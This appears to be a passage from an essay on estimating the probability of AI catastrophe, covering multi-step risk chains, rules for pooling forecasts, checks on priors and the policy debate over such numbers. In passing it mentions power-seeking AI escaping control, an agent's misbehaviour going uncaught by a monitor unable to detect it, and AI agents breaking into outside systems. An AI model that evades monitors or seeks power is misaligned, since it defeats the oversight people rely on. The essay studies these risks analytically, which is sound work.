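Narayanan advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable. In a 2026 reposting of the earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they object only to forecasts of existential risk, which they consider no more rigorous than they were in 2024.

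### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Another way to help experts is to break one hard question into several easier ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, so the product of these probabilities is the probability that every step happens.

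Bates, a health economist, adapted the chain in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and put it to 42 people interested in AI risk. Bates's version starts by assuming that AGI exists, sets no deadline, and separates AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to do harm.

| Step | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI | 65% | Assumed |
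| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 73% |
| Nobody has deliberately given the AI a catastrophic task | Not a separate step | 63% |
| Some systems meet conditions in which they seek or gain dangerous power | 65% | 85% |
| This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 57% |
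| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **19%** |

Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10 percent.

A chain like this shows where people disagree. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts had a product of 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for the full group. About 60 percent of that difference came from one step, whether AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity, which the self-described experts put at 76 percent. Arguing about containing a misbehaving AI would therefore be more productive than arguing about the total.

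Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to give too low an answer, because people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened and they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. Six steps at 60 percent each give about 5 percent. If the first step is 60 percent likely but each later one is 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, the answer is about 35 percent. By the third or fourth step, the respondent should be picturing a world in which much has already gone wrong, which is evidence that people in that world are bad at preventing such things.

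Bates's survey provides a modest test because it also asked respondents for the total directly. The direct answer was 23 percent, compared with 19 percent from the steps. Among experts, the figures were 39 and 30 percent. The error was in the direction critics expected, but it was small. Respondents may have noticed what the steps implied and adjusted their direct answers to match.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. If a second, independent route also has a 5 percent chance, the total is nearly 10 percent. The estimate can also depend on whether the chain describes a good or a bad outcome. Someone who believes a *good* outcome requires six things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, will calculate a 74 percent chance of a bad one. Forecasters can guard against this by writing out both chains and explaining any difference between the results.

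AI forecasters might eventually take over some of this work, since they can answer hundreds of conditional questions without tiring. But according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), nobody yet knows how well their success on ordinary questions will carry over to certain other tasks, and it lists conditional forecasts first among them.

### Rules for pooling

One way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities. The tournament's two median forecasts of extinction, 0.38 percent for the superforecasters and 3 percent for the AI experts, average 1.7 percent. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the *n* forecasters' odds together and taking the *n*th root. The odds against extinction are 262 to 1 for the superforecasters and 32 to 1 for the AI experts. The square root of 262 × 32 is about 92, and odds of 92 to 1 against are a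 probability of 1.1 percent.

The rules diverge much further when opinions range widely. Here are five forecasters, with one of them changed in each of the lower rows:

| Forecasts | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 22% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The lowest becomes one in a billion | 12% | 1% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates, so it hardly changes if a sceptic answers 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean changes a lot, which is a weakness when nobody can tell such small probabilities apart, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

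Averaging the forecasters' probabilities is the natural choice if they represent rival theories, one of which is roughly right. Davidson combined several priors this way, using a weighted average. The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who are equally good but have seen different evidence. It also gives a group the same result whether it updates on new evidence before or after pooling.

The Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians, and some evidence supports this: the median of the tournament's short-range forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. But a median can be low even when a minority of forecasters are worried. The tournament's AI experts gave a median extinction risk of 3 percent, but a quarter of them put it at 12 percent or more, and the quartiles alone imply that their average was at least 3.8 percent.

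### Bates's 1.6 percent

Bates used the 42 survey responses to argue that people interested in AI risk had badly overestimated it. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulations. The geometric mean of the odds gave the headline figure, a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

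The low figure comes mostly from the pooling rule, as a smaller example shows. Suppose there are two steps, and for each one half of the respondents say 90 percent and half say 10 percent. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results of 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent. Their average is 25 percent, the same as the product of the two average answers, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to only 12.5 percent. When the picks are independent, uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the average risk. It does lower the geometric mean, and the effect grows with each step.

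The same 42 responses therefore support very different headlines:

| Order of work | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pool each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply random picks, then take the average | About 9.7% |
| Multiply random picks, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Bates took the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of aliens. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50 percent chance of none. The average is misleading here because the question is whether any civilisations exist. Bates's simulations, however, produce probabilities of a catastrophe, and a gambler would need the average of those. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 1 or 49 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 25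 percent, not the 9 percent that the geometric mean of the odds gives.

In about 5 percent of Bates's simulations, the risk was 50 percent or higher. If each simulation represents a way the world might be, as Bates proposes, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6 percent.

Bates could defend the geometric mean by saying that the simulations represent differing opinions, but random picks would then be hard to justify. They combine one person's answer on alignment with another's on containment, which may produce a view that nobody holds. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. In the two-step example, if the same half of the respondents said 90 percent both times and the other half said 10 percent, the only products would be 81 and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. Bates acknowledges that the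 method does not work when the steps are correlated.

Bates cared less about the headline probability than about the spread of individual forecasts, and that part of the argument still holds. A homeowner told that their house has a 10 percent chance of fire each year might simply buy insurance. But if houses wired by one electrician burn half the time and other houses almost never do, the homeowner should first find out who wired theirs. A pooled probability doesn't distinguish between these situations, so organisers should publish the individual forecasts along with it. For a bet or a cost-benefit calculation that treats those forecasts as rival theories, the average is the right summary, and on Bates's data it is about six times the published figure.

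## Testing whether the number can be defended and used

Forecasters can test a prior before anyone relies on it, whether it came from symmetry, analogy, a model or a panel of experts. The tests below need little more than arithmetic, and each catches a different mistake.

### Six checks on one invented estimate

Suppose researchers have tried for ten years, without success, to build a dependable lie detector for AI models, one that shows whether a model's answer matches what the model has computed internally. A forecaster applies Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial, and reports about a 31 percent chance of success in the next five years, because 1 − 11/16 ≈ 0.31.

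One test is to restate the unknown in another unit. The forecaster put a flat prior on the yearly chance of success. Someone equally ignorant could instead treat every average wait from 1 to 100 years as equally likely, where the average wait is one divided by the yearly chance. After ten years of failure, that prior gives 11 percent instead of 31. As with the cube factory, a large change shows that the choice of scale produced the number, so the forecaster needs to base the number on a fact about the subject instead. The format of the answer can also matter, as it did when the public gave different estimates for extinction in percentages and in odds.

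A forecaster can test the estimate by changing what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years moves it only from 31 to 33 percent, but counting effort instead of time can change it a lot. Suppose the field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far and will use 3,000 more in the next five years. Laplace's rule gives 75 percent if each researcher-year is a trial and 17 percent if each 1 percent increase in the total is a trial. A gap this large means that the forecast depends on a theory of research, in this case on whether discoveries get harder as the work goes on. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson rejected the single researcher-year as a trial for AGI because, if the field kept growing exponentially, even a thousand years of failure would leave the forecaster as confident as before that the next year would bring success.

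One test is to see how much the probability changes with the reference class. If similar software tools have an even chance of completion within ten years, Davidson's formula gives 5/25, or 20 percent. If the lie detector belongs with the ambitious technologies on his list, which took a median of 75 years, the formula gives 5/90, or 6 percent. A class with a median of 299 years gives 2 percent. When the choice of class changes the answer this much, the forecaster should publish the argument for the class with the number, because the number's credibility depends on it.

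One way to test a prior is to check what chance of success it implied for the early years. For the ten years that have already passed, Laplace's rule implied 91 percent and the prior with a 75-year median implied 12 percent. If nobody sensible would have said 91 percent at the start, Laplace's rule put too much probability on early success, and ten failures have corrected only part of the error.

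A forecaster can test the method by applying it to other technologies and counting the breakthroughs it predicts. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, points out that his prior should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If the forecaster can list 20 research goals as old and as ambitious as the lie detector, and each has a 31 percent chance of success within five years, about six should succeed in that time. At 6 percent each, about one should. The forecaster can compare these figures with how many goals on a similar list from five years ago have succeeded since. Davidson proposed a longer version of this test, using the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century.

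If a method predicts far more events than the historical record contains, it gives too high a probability to anything it is applied to. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of humility, puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If Ed treated 100 unlikely disasters this way, he would expect five of them in 50 years. A forecaster can have a good reason to expect more breakthroughs than in the past, as the mathematics of 2026 showed, but must then state the reason and apply it to every item on the list that it affects.

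Forecasters can test an estimate by asking how much evidence would overturn it. Suppose a prototype catches most planted lies in a laboratory, and this result is five times as likely if a dependable tool is less than five years away as it would be otherwise. The result would raise a prior of 31 percent to 69 percent, and a prior of 6 percent to 23 percent. Anyone who thinks one good prototype shouldn't make success more likely than not has a reason to reject the 31 percent prior.

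This check is particularly useful for tiny probabilities. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. A forecaster who fails this check has probably written down a very small number without asking what would change it.

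After the six checks, the forecaster could defend about 6 percent for the lie detector, though a reasonable colleague might prefer 2 or 20 percent.

### Error in the argument itself

A number can pass all these checks and still come from a mistaken argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

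P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a model's estimate of a risk is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 percent. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so refining the model until its estimate fell to one in a billion would hardly change the overall risk.

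A 1 percent chance of error isn't unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

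The mistake can be in the calculation, in the model or in the underlying theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of a disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, there would be a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. There was in fact a flaw. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the analysis had made no allowance for the anthropic shadow. (Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument doesn't have to mean a dangerous machine.)

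*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts reviewing such experiments. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later collider would create a disastrous black hole. If the argument for that figure has even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster would then be one in a million, the probability of disaster from this source alone is about 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times as large.

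For AI, the weak point is often the assumption that failures are independent. In the earlier example of an agent and its monitor, uncaught misbehaviour rose from one run in a million to one in 10,000 if the monitor couldn't detect the particular kind of misbehaviour the agent engaged in. A 10 percent chance that the monitor has this flaw puts the overall rate at about one in 92,000, eleven times the figure in the safety argument.

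An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. For a moderate estimate, such as 10 percent, the correction is small and could go either way. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so any sizeable correction must be upward. A more serious difficulty is that the formula depends on P(*X* | not *A*), which is a guess. If the risk would still be only one in a million when the model is wrong, the total in the first example stays at one in a million.

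Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each support one in a million and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand. The total probability then falls from one in ten thousand to about two in a million. Two tests of the same model by the same company, using the same scenarios, would lower it much less.

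### The case against using such numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that lawmakers should ignore forecasts of extinction from AI. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or good personal judgement, and that none of these is available for extinction. No model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, which they treat as another reason to ignore the forecasts.

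They accept that no reference class is perfect. Car insurers can tolerate estimates that shift by perhaps 20 percent depending on the data, and even the collapse of the Soviet Union had parallels. But they think that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Hickman replies that governments already face risks without a clear reference class, such as nuclear escalation, and that forecasts of them can still be informative. Metaculus users raised their forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still predicting that it would not. The invasion began on 24 February.

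This is a good defence of forecasting wars, but little of it applies to forecasting extinction. There had been many invasions before, and the question had an answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is strong for the overall probability of extinction but weaker for some of the steps that lead to it. For example, there is now a record, though an incomplete one, of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

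The premise about theory rests on a contrast with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. There is no comparable relationship for AI. An example from titotal suggests that even a good record of smaller events may not be enough. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years, but titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because a slight bend in the curve could make it a thousand times smaller.

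The best reply is that the lack of a theory leaves the risk unknown and doesn't show that it's small. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk can't be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to argue for this claim in a later essay, but the unreliability of the forecasts alone doesn't support it.

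The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make a forecast of extinction credible, just as an excellent record on elections wouldn't convince anyone that aliens will land within a year. They add that scoring rules barely penalise exaggerated tail risks, and that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly gave speculative reasons instead of quantitative models. Hickman replies that using words instead of numbers would be worse. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely.

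Hickman also suggests giving more weight to people who have predicted AI progress well. The tournament offers little support for this, since accuracy on its short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Stating a probability as a number also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

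Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that a government shouldn't use the numbers to justify restrictions. They argue that a liberal state owes its citizens reasons that those citizens can't reasonably reject. It can't, for example, ask companies to stop releasing AI models openly because of a probability that nobody can explain. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

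In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) places the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss the risk. Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove the need to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. In 1986, NASA had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on a freezing morning, with no large statistical trials to consult. Its managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000. After the shuttle exploded, the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

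Price is right that a decision remains, and anyone who makes it acts *as if* the risk were above or below some level. But this doesn't settle who carries the burden of proof. Price's general rule is that the burden should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do, which is why courts demand strong proof before they convict. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that rule and say that needlessly restricting a useful technology is like a wrongful conviction. They and Price disagree about which error is worse, and about how likely disaster has to be before restriction is justified.

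Another reader of the essay raises a problem that neither side addresses. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't contain that information. The case for a law is stronger if it would halve a 5 percent risk than if it would leave a 20 percent risk unchanged. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, but there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies try to make their models controllable as part of making a good product.

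### Halpern's objection to a single number

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also wanted more attention to decisions when he reviewed Davidson's report. He had no better single estimate, but he objected that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that we know to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50 percent for heads, though we know much more about the first. He also suspected that ten clever people would think of factors that Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research, or a country that attacks a rival to stop it from reaching AGI first. Halpern would have kept a set of weighted priors and used a decision rule that accounts for the disagreement among them.

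Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis. Comparing decision rules would have meant listing the possible actions and working out how good each would be for different arrival dates of AGI. He agreed that merging several priors into one suits people who maximise expected utility, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability, but not people who follow certain other rules. To show the difference, he made up a choice about whether to invest in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

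| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Of five equally weighted views, four hold that AGI is far away and one that it's near. The expected utility of investing is 0.6, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises expected utility doesn't invest.

Halpern prefers a rule called minimax weighted expected regret. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) sets it out in full. An action's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best available payoff. For each view, the decision maker calculates the action's expected regret and multiplies it by the view's weight, with weights scaled so that the highest is 1. The action's score is the highest of these results, and the rule selects the action with the lowest score. In Davidson's example, investing has a regret of 1 if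 AGI is far away and 0 if it's near, so it scores 1. Not investing has a regret of 0 if AGI is far away and 2 if it's near, so it scores 2, and the rule favors investing.

The two rules disagree only when the chance that AGI is near is between 11 and 33 percent. Expected utility favours investing only above that range, while the regret rule also favours it within the range. If the weight of the "near" view falls to *w* while the others stay at 1, not investing scores 2*w*, so the regret rule favours investing as long as *w* is above one half, which is an 11 percent chance when we convert the weights into probabilities.

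The 11 percent, however, depends on having four "far" views. With 99 "far" views and one "near" view, all equally weighted, the regret rule would still recommend investing, although the "near" view would have only 1 percent of the weight. Supporters of the rule can reasonably answer that 99 versions of one opinion shouldn't count as 99 opinions, but the result then depends on which views are listed and how credible each one seems, and these judgements are as hard to defend as a prior.

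Halpern and Leung acknowledge another odd feature of the rule, which is that adding an option can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose Davidson's investor could also put the money into a venture that pays 5 if AGI is far away and loses 2 if it's near. With this option added and all weights at 1, the venture and safety research both score 5, and not investing scores 4. Adding the venture, which the rule rejects, makes the investor keep the money instead of funding safety research. Under expected utility, a new option can win, but it can't change the order of the others.

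The rule's advantages are that it doesn't require false confidence and that it responds to evidence. Each observation lowers the weights of views that made it unlikely. If a stable process produces the observations, the weight settles on the view closest to the truth and the rule comes to agree with expected utility. An AI agent that stays the same through thousands of tests might meet that condition, but AGI research changes every year, so the weights may never settle.

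It seems better to use expected utility by default and examine the payoffs carefully, since they often lead to the cautious answer anyway. If investing when AGI is near were worth 6 instead of 3, its expected utility would be 1.2, and both rules would recommend it.

### When the exact prior doesn't matter

Two people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a share *e* of a loss *L*. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above

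*p*\* = *C* / (*eL*).

The expected gain rises linearly with the probability, so it's enough to test the two ends of the range. If both ends are above *p*\*, or both are below it, every prior in between leads to the same decision. In that case, the choice of rule doesn't matter either. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected payoff under every prior also has the lower expected regret, so it is also the choice under the regret rule.

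For the company with 10,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one serious failure in the next million runs was 0.01, 15, 63, 90 or 99 percent, depending on the prior. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million and a $20,000 backup system would prevent all of the damage. The break-even probability is 0.2 percent, so the backup is worth buying under four of the five priors. The company only has to decide whether it believes the fifth, which gave 0.01 percent and puts half of its weight on an agent that can never fail. If the backup cost $500, the break-even probability would be 0.005 percent and the backup would be worth buying under all five priors.

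Defensible estimates for the lie detector ranged from 2 to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, a company whose safety plan needs the tool within five years should expect the plan to fail.

For extinction, Price suggests a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk of one in ten million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is 38,000 times that. By this standard, governments should take the risk seriously whether the superforecasters or the AI experts, who said 3 percent, are right. The disagreement could still determine whether an expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development, is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence adds that such policies should also hold up if the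 risk is high.

When the break-even point falls inside the range of priors, a new option may be more useful than a better prior. Suppose the company would earn $5 million from its million runs and is choosing between launching without a backup and cancelling. The break-even probability of a failure is then 50 percent, and cancelling is the better choice under three of the five priors. Launching with the $20,000 backup earns $4.98 million whichever prior is right. This is better than cancelling under all five priors, and better than launching without a backup under four. Under the fifth, the backup reduces expected earnings by about $19,000.
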